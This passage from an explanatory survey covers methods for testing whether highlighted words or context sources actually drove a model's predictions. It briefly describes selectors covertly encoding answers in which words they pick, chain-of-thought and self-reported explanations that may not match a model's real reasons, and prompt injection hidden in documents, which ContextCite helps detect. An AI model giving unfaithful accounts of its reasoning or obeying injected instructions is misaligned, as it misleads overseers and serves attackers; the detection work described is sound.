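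Each choice is either 0 or 1, so ordinary gradients cannot pass through it. Lei and colleagues therefore sampled several selections for each text, calculated the loss for each, and adjusted the selector to make those with lower loss more likely. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, a 2019 successor, sought to avoid this difficulty and reported a lower prediction error on the same task.

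That task uses beer reviews from a website where people rate appearance, smell and palate separately. The model predicts each rating, and the words it selects as its rationale should come from the part of the review about that aspect. To check this, Lei and colleagues used 994 reviews in which people had labeled each sentence by aspect. The table shows the percentage of selected words that came from a sentence about the right aspect.

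| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector, each word chosen independently | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Selector, each choice depends on earlier ones | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

All methods marked about 13% or 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other aspects. The selectors found the right sentences more often than attention did. However, any word from the right sentence counts as correct, even "the", so the figures measure whether the rationale is on topic. The test is also fairly easy because, as *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) points out, each aspect often takes up a single sentence, which a selector can find by its subject alone.

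### How a selection can give away the answer

The selector receives the whole text, so its choice of words can encode the answer for the predictor. The design therefore does not guarantee faithfulness, even though the predictor cannot use words it never receives.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives an example in which the selector has learned to classify texts by itself. It keeps only the first word if the answer is Negative and only the last word if the answer is Positive. The predictor learns this code and is always right. For the negative text "the movie is not fascinating", the rationale would be "the".

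The penalties even favor the code. The rationale "the" has a penalty of λ₁ + λ₂, which is λ₁ less than the penalty for "not fascinating". The code can also use punctuation, such as a full stop for positive texts and a comma for negative ones.

Real selections can come close to this. One beer review described a cloudy, yellowish beer that looked "pretty gross". Lei and colleagues' method selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow" and two occurrences of "no". In a variant of the method, the selector was given the predicted class. This variant did worse, selecting ". looks" and the two occurrences of "no".

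Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that if the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many input features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of features selected uses at most one feature. This is possible because the choice of feature can stand for the class. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, a method called L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while giving the predictor a single pixel. One pixel's value carries almost no information about the digit, so the selector must have recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position.

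Jethani and colleagues also found that such methods leave out features that only determine which other evidence matters. In their example, a patient has chest pain, and a blood test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. The selector can use the troponin value to select the appropriate image but leave the blood test out of the explanation a doctor would see.

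*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* proposes a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the class from the words left out. The selector earns a reward when this network does badly. If the rationale is only "the", the complement predictor still sees "movie is not fascinating" and can easily predict the class, so the selector no longer earns this reward by using the code. If the rationale is "not fascinating", the complement predictor sees only "the movie is", which doesn't reveal the class. With the extra network, the rationale for the cloudy beer became "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

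This ensures that the selected words contain the evidence if training finds the best solution. But the predictor might not use their meaning, because the selector could include the real evidence and still signal the class through which words it selects.

Jethani and colleagues propose a test for such signals, called EVAL-X. They train a separate network on inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being removed. This network isn't trained on the selector's choices, so it can't learn a code. They then give it the selected features. If it received only "the", it would have to guess, and its low accuracy would reveal the problem. A new network trained on the rationales themselves would not work as a test, because it could learn the code too. They also built REAL-X, a selection method that uses a predictor trained on random selections in the same way.

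### Language models built to be explained

Selectors and predictors of this kind are classifiers. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) build the explanation into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They work at Guide Labs, which developed the model.

They require two conditions before they call an attribution faithful:

- **Agreement:** the attribution scores predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model, within a stated tolerance.
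- **Validity:** training has prepared the model for those interventions.

In their view, gradients fail on agreement because the effect of a tiny change can differ from the effect of removing a word. Removal methods fail on validity if the baseline, such as a list of zeros, never appeared in training.

Steerling-8B addresses validity through its training. It is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in text in which anywhere from none to all of the tokens are randomly masked, so mask tokens are a normal part of its input. The innovation is in the model, since the attribution scores come from ordinary leave-one-out, which replaces part of the input with a mask and measures the change in the output token's logit.

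Agreement depends on the intervention. For the toy scorer, the leave-one-out scores satisfy agreement when someone removes a single word, but not when they remove both "not" and "fascinating", because the sum of the two words' scores counts the interaction between them twice. A developer who claims faithfulness should therefore say which interventions the claim covers. The definition by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues always refers to a stated family of interventions.

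A model that has learned to fill in masked words may infer a masked word from its context, so masking, like replacing words with plausible alternatives, can understate the importance of predictable words.

The full definition of an inherently interpretable model is stricter. The scored variables must be part of the calculation that produces the output, people must be able to describe them correctly, and together they must account for a stated share of the prediction. These requirements matter most for another part of Steerling-8B, which divides each logit among more than 33,000 labeled concepts, such as sports or a formal tone, plus a remainder. The division is exact, but a label can still be incomplete. If the concept "sports" also carries information about gender, its score correctly predicts the effect of changing the concept, but the label leaves out part of the reason for that effect.

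Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power, although developers often assume that such constraints make a model weaker. The concept module accounts for 4% of its parameters. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure the accuracy of the model's highlights.

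### Asking the model which words mattered

Asking a chatbot to list the words that decided its answer takes one extra message and no access to the model's internals. But the list is generated text, and ordinary training does not tie it to the calculation behind the earlier answer. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues raise the same objection to chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before answering. They argue that this reasoning cannot be relied on to match the calculation, because the model may reach its answer for reasons other than the ones it states.

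If a language model scored reviews only by the word "movie", as the second toy scorer does, its explanation could well list "not" and "fascinating" instead, because people explain such judgements that way in its training text.

An investigator can test a model's list of the words it used. If the list is accurate, removing those words should change the answer more often than removing the same number of other words, and the list should overlap with the words that have the highest leave-one-out scores for the same answer. Overlap on easy examples proves little, since anyone could guess that "not fascinating" matters without knowing anything about the model.

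Texts where the model relies on something unexpected make a better test. The classifier Ribeiro and colleagues examined used the word "Posting" to recognise messages about atheism. If a language model relied on the same word, including "Posting" in its list would be good evidence that it can report what it used. A list of only religious words would look sensible but fail the test. Another check is to tell the model that it gave the opposite answer and ask again for the decisive words. If it readily produces a convincing list, its lists are probably justifications made up after the fact.

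## How can one test whether the highlighted words drove the prediction?

Highlighted words can be tested, whichever method chose them, by removing them from the input and checking how the prediction changes. If they drove the prediction, it should weaken when they are removed and remain when only they are kept. Researchers have developed scores for both effects. However, these scores depend on how a model processes texts with missing words, and most models were trained on few such texts.

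### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, and proposed ways to score a model's own highlights. Two of their scores concern faithfulness. If m(x) is the probability that the model gives its predicted class for the full text x, and r is the set of highlighted words, then

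**comprehensiveness** = m(x) − m(x without r)

**sufficiency** = m(x) − m(r alone).

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model loses confidence without the highlighted words. A low sufficiency score is good because it means the highlighted words alone preserve the prediction. Either score can be negative if the model becomes more confident on the shortened text.

In the running example, the predicted class is Negative. Its score is −S, which is 1 for the full sentence.

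| Highlight | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score of the highlight alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| "fascinating" | 0 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| "not fascinating" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The toy scorer's prediction depends on "not" and "fascinating" together, yet adding "fascinating" to a highlight of "not" lowers comprehensiveness from 3 to 1. The score drops because removing only "not" turns the sentence into praise, while removing both words leaves it neutral. Sufficiency gives the more sensible result here, since only the full phrase preserves the prediction. Anyone who reports comprehensiveness alone may therefore prefer an incomplete highlight.

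A longer highlight usually preserves more of the prediction, so DeYoung and colleagues set the number of highlighted words for each dataset to the average number that people had marked.

### The deletion curve

Any fixed length is somewhat arbitrary. A deletion curve avoids the choice by removing more and more words, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and recording the prediction score at each stage. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens and average the falls:

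AOPC = 1/(|B| + 1) · Σₖ [m(x) − m(x without rₖ)].

Here |B| is the number of stages, rₖ is the set of words removed by stage k, and k runs from 0 (the unaltered text) to |B|. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". The same average works for sufficiency, with words kept instead of removed.

The toy sentence is short enough to remove one word at a time. For the class Negative, the Shapley values are +1.5 for "not" and −0.5 for "fascinating", so "fascinating" ranks last, below the three words that have no effect. The leave-one-out scores are 3 for "not" and 1 for "fascinating", so "fascinating" ranks second.

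| Order of the words | Average comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Average sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values: not, the, movie, is, fascinating | 2.17 | 0.83 |
| Leave-one-out: not, fascinating, the, movie, is | 1.17 | 0.33 |
| Random order, averaged over all possible orders | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the same sentence and scorer, Shapley values do clearly better on comprehensiveness, while leave-one-out does clearly better on sufficiency. Each is only slightly better than a random order on its weaker measure. Sun's thesis concludes more generally that no single metric is enough for all tasks.

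DeYoung and colleagues also used random scores for comparison, because the size of a fall depends on the model. The table shows averages for classifiers built on BERT. The e-SNLI dataset is a version of SNLI in which people marked the important words.

| Scores from | Film reviews: compr. | Film reviews: suff. | FEVER: compr. | FEVER: suff. | e-SNLI: compr. | e-SNLI: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
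| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

The random scores in the last row serve as a baseline. They match attention's sufficiency of 0.122 on FEVER and do better than attention on e-SNLI. LIME has the best value in every column. This is partly to be expected, because LIME derives its scores from the model's outputs on texts with missing words, and the test also removes words.

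### Confident answers to nonsense

The main objection to all such tests is that text with missing words is unlike anything the model was trained on, so its output may be poor evidence of how it processes ordinary text. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a procedure called input reduction to demonstrate this problem. The procedure repeatedly removes the least important word and recalculates the importance of the rest, for as long as the prediction stays the same.

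One example is the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", paired with a paragraph about Nikola Tesla. When the question was cut to the single word "did", the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. A highlight on "did" would therefore have a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the full question's score of 0.

On average, Feng and colleagues could reduce the questions in this reading-comprehension dataset to 2.27 words, and the second sentence of each SNLI pair to 1.50 words. People scored an F1 of 31.72 on the reduced questions, compared with 80.58 on the originals. Other participants saw each reduced question next to a version cut at random to the same length, and preferred the reduced question only 53.7% of the time.

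The meaning of such a result depends on the case. The procedure removed "Broncos" first from the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", although the paragraph mentions two teams and the question makes no sense without the name. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the model, not in the explanation. The model gave the name little weight, so leave-one-out would correctly leave it unmarked.

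Other cases are harder to interpret. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one supposedly unimportant word was removed. Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity, which means that a small change to the input can drastically change the explanation even when the prediction stays the same. They attribute confident answers on nonsensical inputs to a different cause, overconfidence, because training never teaches a model to be unsure about such inputs. A model that is highly confident when given only "did" could be ignoring the rest of the question or reacting arbitrarily to a meaningless input, and the sufficiency score would be the same in both cases.

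### What a missing word tells the reader

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to tests that remove words because the size of the change in the prediction may have little to do with what the model learned, which is what readers expect an explanation to show. Earlier critics had objected that nobody can tell whether a prediction score falls because information is missing or because the input looks strange. Hase and colleagues reply that the two causes need not be separated for a single trained model, because removing the words did change its prediction.

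Their example is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only a mask token as input. This token never appeared in the sentiment training, so the model's output for it depends largely on the model's random starting values and on technical settings. Every attribution score depends on that output, so two models that learned exactly the same things from the data could give the same word different scores.

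Hase and colleagues also showed that it is easy to do well on the tests. They drew random sets of words, measured each set's sufficiency, and kept the set with the best score. With both methods limited to about 1,000 model runs, this random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. On SNLI it scored −1.54 percentage points and LIME scored 20.00, where lower is better. The two methods were closer on comprehensiveness, and LIME won more often than it lost.

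The random search had an advantage over LIME because it optimised the number that the test reports. The result is therefore weaker evidence against LIME than it first appears, and stronger evidence against the test. A search that tries enough fragments will find some, like "did", that raise the model's confidence for no good reason.

### Training the model on incomplete text

One remedy is to train the model on incomplete texts as well. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text, with the same label but with 5% to 50% of the tokens remaining. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. When they removed random words from the test texts, these models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than models trained only on complete texts.

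The explanations scored worse afterwards. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the best comprehensiveness that random search could find fell from 55.78 to 31.62. On SNLI, its sufficiency rose from −1.54 to 15.38. Hase and colleagues think part of the earlier success came from models reacting erratically to unfamiliar inputs, and that it is a mistake to prefer ordinary models because their explanations score better.

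Feng and colleagues also retrained their models, but to be as unsure as possible on the reduced texts. Accuracy on the reading-comprehension data stayed about the same (77.41 before, 78.03 after), and the average reduced question grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words. Hase's models learn instead to guess the right class from a fragment. Whether a highlight counts as sufficient therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model to respond to fragments.

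Both remedies require the ability to retrain the model, and they explain the retrained version rather than the one that made the original prediction. The EVAL-X test, described earlier for models that select their own rationale, leaves the model unchanged and evaluates the highlighted words with a separate network. But Hase and colleagues point out that the result may then not reflect what the original model does. Steerling-8B is better suited to these tests because its original training included masked text.

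### Softer removal and equal amounts of text

Another proposal, by Zhao and Shan in 2024, is to remove words by degrees. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, describe how it works for models that generate text:

1. Express all attribution scores as numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Keep each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score, and otherwise set it to zero.
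3. Measure how far the model's probabilities for the next token move. Call this distance Δ.
4. Set every embedding to zero and measure the distance again. Call it Δ₀.

Soft sufficiency is max(0, Δ₀ − Δ)/Δ₀. For soft comprehensiveness, the tester keeps each token with probability 1 minus its score and calculates Δ/Δ₀. Higher is better for both.

This uses the full range of scores instead of a cut-off, but it only partly answers the objection about unnatural inputs. Every sampled text still has tokens with zero embeddings, and Huang and Chan accept that such inputs may differ from real text.

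They also found that the soft scores favour methods that assign high scores on average, because these keep more of the text. On IMDb film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, attention kept 17 and integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores therefore beat both established methods on soft sufficiency, with 0.132 against 0.052 for attention and 0.089 for integrated gradients.

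Their correction is to raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average over the m tokens equals a target π:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π.

For example, α = 0.5 changes a score of 0.25 to 0.5. The words keep the same ranking by score, and all methods now keep the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π between 0.05 and 0.95 and summarise the results.

After the correction, random scores had the lowest average soft sufficiency for both models tested, a Llama and a Mistral model. But on comprehensiveness, random scores beat every attribution method for one model and all but one method for the other on the short film-review sentences of SST2. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan can't say whether this is because the models need more context to do the task at all or because the methods put the top words in the wrong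 order.

The one exception on SST2 was Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan introduce in the same paper and which combines gradients with attention. It has the highest average comprehensiveness for both models, but for one of them this depends entirely on BoolQ, where all the values are several times larger than elsewhere. For that model, the average over the other four datasets is 0.550 for Grad-ELLM and 0.567 for plain attention.

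### Comparing different models

The highest and lowest possible AOPC also depend on the model, which matters when comparing explanations across models. The toy scorer and the scorer without interaction, S = 0.5F − 1.5N, both give the running example a score of −1. Ranking the words by leave-one-out gives an average comprehensiveness of 1.17 for the class Negative with both scorers. This is the highest value any ranking can reach for the scorer without interaction, but the best ranking for the toy scorer reaches 2.17.

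*Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses similar toy models to show that such limits can make comparisons between models misleading, and questions the conclusions of many influential studies that made such comparisons. It proposes normalising the score so that each model's worst order counts as 0 and its best as 1. Leave-one-out then gets 0.45 for the original toy scorer and 1 for the other.

Finding the limits can take a lot of computation. Five words have 120 possible orders, but 20 words have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so longer texts need shortcuts or approximations. Normalising also doesn't solve the problem of unnatural inputs, because the best order may score high because the model reacts oddly to a fragment.

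### Tests with a known answer

All these tests would be unnecessary if someone knew in advance which words the model used. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, arranged for this by planting the answer in the training data:

1. Choose a shortcut, such as an invented token that always goes with the label Positive.
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert the token at a random place and set the label to match it, whatever the text says. Add the copies to the original data, which makes it 20% larger.
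3. Train one model on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. A model that has learned the shortcut should almost always be right, while one that has never seen it should be right only half the time.
5. Apply each explanation method to the model that learned the shortcut, and count how many of the planted tokens it ranks at the top.

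The models trained on planted tokens reached at least 99.7% accuracy in step 4, while the others reached 50%. Since nothing else in the texts predicted the label, the planted tokens must have determined the predictions.

Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of shortcut. In the first, a single token determined the label. In the second, a token determined the label only when another special token was present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label, and neither token was predictive on its own. Real models learn similar patterns; film-review classifiers, for example, have learned to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review.

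The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top in IMDb reviews, for an LSTM and for BERT.

| Method | LSTM: single token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: single token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
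| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

For BERT, the norm of the gradient was clearly the best method, even though some researchers had dismissed it because it has no sign. For the LSTM, it found only about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts, and the other methods did much better on ordered pairs. A method that did well on an easy shortcut could also do poorly on a harder one. For the LSTM, gradient times input found every token in the single-token shortcut but only 35% of the tokens in the token-in-context shortcut.

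Small technical choices changed the results as much as the choice of method did. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the slopes of each token instead of taking their norm, the gradient's score for BERT fell to between 0.34 and 0.46. Integrated gradients with padding tokens as the baseline found 79% of the single tokens in short reviews but only 14% of the tokens in ordered pairs. With mask tokens as the baseline, it found 71% of each.

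On this evidence, Bastings and colleagues recommend the norm of the gradient to BERT users who suspect that a simple combination of tokens determines the label. This advice may not extend to larger models, because the plain gradient did worse than random scores on most tasks in the Layer-wise Target Propagation tests of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. However, the difference may come from the type of test as well as the model.

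Planted shortcuts are limited evidence because they are far more clear-cut than most of what a model learns from real text. Bastings and colleagues tested them only on English texts with two classes, and trained each model only once. The scoring can also count a correct explanation as a failure. If "not fascinating" were the planted pair, Shapley values for Negative would rank "not" first and "fascinating" last. They would get credit for finding only half of the pair, even though the low rank is correct because "fascinating" counts against Negative on average.

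### How often methods disagree

Bastings and colleagues compare four methods on one film review and one BERT model. The gradient norm gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer checking whether the model associates actors' names with a label would find support for either answer.

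The planted-token results set a lower limit on how often two methods rank different words first. In short film reviews with a single planted token, the gradient norm ranked that token first in 99% of texts for BERT and gradient times input did so in 29%, so the two methods must have disagreed on the top word in at least 70% of texts. Integrated gradients with mask tokens ranked it first in 71%, so it must have disagreed with gradient times input in at least 42%. LIME ranked it first in 98%, so it must have agreed with the gradient norm in at least 97%.

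Each of these texts had one clear answer, so whenever two methods disagreed, at least one was wrong. In ordinary texts, two methods can disagree and both be right. For example, leave-one-out and Shapley values give different results for "fascinating" because they measure different things. Similar methods can also make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that they are accurate.

### A proof that some scores cannot answer some questions

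People often use attribution scores to predict what a model would do if the input changed. They assume that increasing a feature with a positive score will raise the output, or that a feature with a score of 0 does not matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that neither inference is safe for a large group of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. The proof rests on these assumptions:

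- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline to the input.
- The method is linear. If the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user asks about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any given way near the input and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

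Under these assumptions, every combination of attribution score and behaviour near the input occurs in some model. The three one-feature models below show why. Each follows straight lines between the values in the table and continues in the same direction beyond x = 2.

| Model | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = 2 | Effect of a slight increase at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
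| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | Output rises |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | Output falls |

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, every complete method must give x a score of 1 in all three models, because that is the total change in the output. The user therefore can't use the score to predict how a slight increase in x would change the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result in terms of a user who must choose between two descriptions of the model, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", and who sees only the attribution scores. Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first description, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly choosing the second, each for the least favourable model. The theorem says that

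specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both. This already reaches the limit, so no rule for interpreting the scores can guarantee a better result.

The theorem covers the worst case, so the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested them on networks trained on eight real datasets of tables and images, and SHAP and integrated gradients still performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but no method did better on images. They also proved that for one very simple family of curves, the sign of a complete and linear score gives the wrong direction more than a quarter of the time.

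None of these datasets contained text, and the assumption of continuous features doesn't fit words, which are either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to discrete features only if they can take more than a few values. A similar failure can still occur with words. The toy scorer and the scorer S = 0.5F − 1.5N have the same Shapley values, but deleting "fascinating" from the running example raises the toy scorer's score from −1 to 0 and lowers S from −1 to −1.5.

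Despite this result, complete and linear scores correctly divide a prediction score, and for a linear model they also predict the effect of changes. The plain gradient correctly detects whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature, but this is of limited use for text because words cannot change slightly. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that scores for whole groups can succeed. This is another reason to score "not fascinating" as a unit.

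Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on actors' names can replace the names in a few hundred reviews and count how many predictions change. Replacing the names rather than deleting them keeps the sentences natural. The highlight is still useful for deciding which words to try.

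## Which input tokens account for generated text?

A classifier makes one prediction per text, but a chatbot makes a separate prediction for every token it writes. Each token then becomes part of the input for the next one. For a prompt x and generated tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole response is

P(response | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

The prompt can affect a late token directly or by influencing the tokens generated before it. An explanation has to make clear which of these effects it measures.

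Nguyen illustrates this with a prompt that asks for a French translation of "The dog is black." The model writes "Le chien est noir", and someone wants to know why it wrote "noir". The words "Le chien est" make an adjective likely at this point, while "black" determines which adjective. Integrated gradients can answer at least three questions about this sentence:

| Question | Text to explain | Tokens that can receive a score |
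|---|---|---|
| Which tokens helped the model predict the next word? | "noir" | The prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Given the words so far, which part of the prompt led to the next word? | "noir" | The prompt |
| Which part of the prompt led to the whole translation? | "Le chien est noir" | The prompt |

The highest scores fell on "Le chien est" for the first question and on "black" for the second. Both results are correct, but a reader who sees only the highlight can't tell which question it answers.

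### The five choices in an attribution contract

Nguyen proposes that anyone who publishes attribution scores for generated text should state five choices, which together form an **attribution contract**. Their initials spell SCOPE:

- **Score:** the number being explained, such as a logit or a log-probability.
- **Conditioning:** what stays fixed. A fixed token remains in the input, but the method neither alters it nor gives it a score.
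- **Output:** the text being explained, from a single token to the whole response.
- **Process:** how the model generates text. Most models write from left to right, but a diffusion model such as Steerling-8B fills in masked positions over several rounds. An analyst can then also ask which round settled the answer.
- **Eligible features:** the parts of the input that can receive a score.

The contract helps prevent an error that Nguyen calls the **self-attribution fallacy**. Suppose a developer finds a false statement in a summary and calculates attribution scores for both the source document and the summary written so far. If most of the attribution falls on the summary, the developer may conclude that the document played no part and try to change how the model generates text. But the scores only show which tokens helped predict the next one. If the developer holds the summary so far constant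 and scores only the document, they may find a passage that the model misread.

Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, to measure how much attribution the model's own tokens receive. The model answered 120 questions from the Natural Questions dataset in up to 16 tokens each. The table shows how the attribution was divided, ignoring signs.

| Part of the input | Average share of attribution |
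|---|---|
| Tokens that mark the parts of the conversation | 36% |
| The model's own earlier tokens | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt (the developer's general instructions) | 10% |

The model's own tokens received more attribution than the question, so these scores do not explain the generated text in terms of the prompt alone. Much of the 36% fell on a token that only marks the beginning of the text. In longer responses, the model's own tokens make up more of the input, so their share of the attribution may be larger.

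Nguyen then fixed the earlier tokens and scored only the prompt, which also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and the two shared only 56% of their top five tokens on average. The ranking can change because integrated gradients now follows a different path, with the earlier tokens present from the start instead of fading in with the prompt.

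The choice of score also mattered, since rankings based on a token's probability and on its log-probability had a correlation of only 0.47. At any single point, both scores give the same ranking, because the slope of the probability is the slope of the log-probability multiplied by the probability. But integrated gradients averages slopes from many points, and using the probability gives more weight to points where the model already assigns the token a high probability.

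### When the scores do not add up

Integrated gradients scores should add up to the change in output, a property called completeness, but on OLMoE they did not. This is because OLMoE is a **mixture-of-experts** model, whose layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The router may switch experts as the embeddings move from the baseline to the real input. This can make the output jump, and gradients do not capture such jumps.

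Suppose one expert outputs a constant 0 on the first half of the path, and another outputs a constant −1 on the second half. The slope is 0 on both halves, so every token gets a score of 0, even though the output falls by 1.

Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the real change, as a percentage of that change. More steps should reduce the gap, but its median over 60 questions was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen fixed the routing to the experts used for the real input, the gap fell to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. Switching between experts therefore caused much but not all of the error.

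In Steerling-8B, which has no such switching, the gap generally shrank as the number of steps grew. Nguyen, who works at Steerling's developer, Guide Labs, acknowledges that the two models differ in many other ways.

The scores for OLMoE were still useful for ranking tokens. Removing tokens in order of their scores did better than removing them in random order for 91% of the output tokens. The size of the gap was only weakly related to success on this test, so analysts should check completeness and ranking separately. If the scores explain a response, analysts should remove parts of the prompt and measure the probability of that same response, rather than generate a new one.

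### How ContextCite scores the passages in a prompt

When a language model answers a question about documents it was given, **context attribution** identifies which parts of those documents led it to write a particular statement. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from finding passages that support the statement, which is the usual purpose of citations. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no passage supports the result, but context attribution should still point to the misread sentence.

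ContextCite works as follows:

1. Divide the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them. Each source has a 50% chance of staying.
3. Calculate the probability that the model would write the original statement after reading the shortened context. The model does not write a new response.
4. Convert the probability p to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and is therefore easier to fit with a linear model.
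5. Repeat this with other random selections, for example 32 times.
6. Fit a linear model to the results. The weight of each source is its attribution score.

In symbols, the fit minimises

Σ [ logit p(v) − b − Σ wᵢvᵢ ]² + λ Σ |wᵢ|,

where vᵢ is 1 if source i is present and 0 if it is not, wᵢ is its score, and b is the starting amount. The first sum covers all the random selections. The last term, known as the LASSO penalty, reduces most of the scores to exactly 0.

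One example used 32 selections for a context of 98 sentences, which is too few measurements for an ordinary linear fit to determine a score for each sentence. The penalty favours a solution that uses few sentences. This is reasonable if few of them matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found to be common in summaries and question answering. In the example, a response about the weather in Antarctica depended mainly on two sentences, and removing both had an effect close to the sum of removing each separately.

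Random removal also helps when two sources contain the same information. Leave-one-out would give both a score near 0, as it did for "dull" and "boring". ContextCite removes both in about a quarter of its selections, so it can detect that they matter.

To explain one sentence of a longer response, ContextCite keeps the earlier part of the response fixed and calculates the probability of that sentence alone. If the model relied on knowledge from its training, no source should receive a high score.

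Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on Wikipedia questions, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. They removed the highest-scoring sources and measured how far the log-probability of each statement fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of removing other sources at random. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention, and similarity in meaning between source and statement. Averaged attention came close for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. Both tests remove sources, as ContextCite does, which gives it some advantage over methods that don't.

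ContextCite can also help detect **prompt injection**, where an attacker hides instructions in a document to control the model's response. When an attack succeeded, ContextCite gave the injected text the highest score more than 95% of the time.

### Reducing the number of model runs

Leave-one-out is simpler than ContextCite but needs a run for every source, which is expensive for long documents. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, list three shortcuts used by AttriBoT, a 2025 method that approximates leave-one-out:

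- **Caching.** A model that reads from left to right can store its intermediate results. When a source is missing, the results for the text before it stay the same, so the model only has to process what follows.
- **Hierarchical attribution.** The method scores large sections first, then the sentences within the most important ones. For 100 paragraphs of ten sentences each, this could mean 100 runs for the paragraphs and 30 for the sentences of the top three, instead of 1,000.
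- **Proxy models.** A smaller, cheaper model takes the place of the one being explained.

Hierarchical search and proxy models can change what the scores measure, but caching does not. A hierarchical search may miss a fact that occurs in two sections, because removing either section alone has little effect. A proxy model may rely on different sentences than the original model does.

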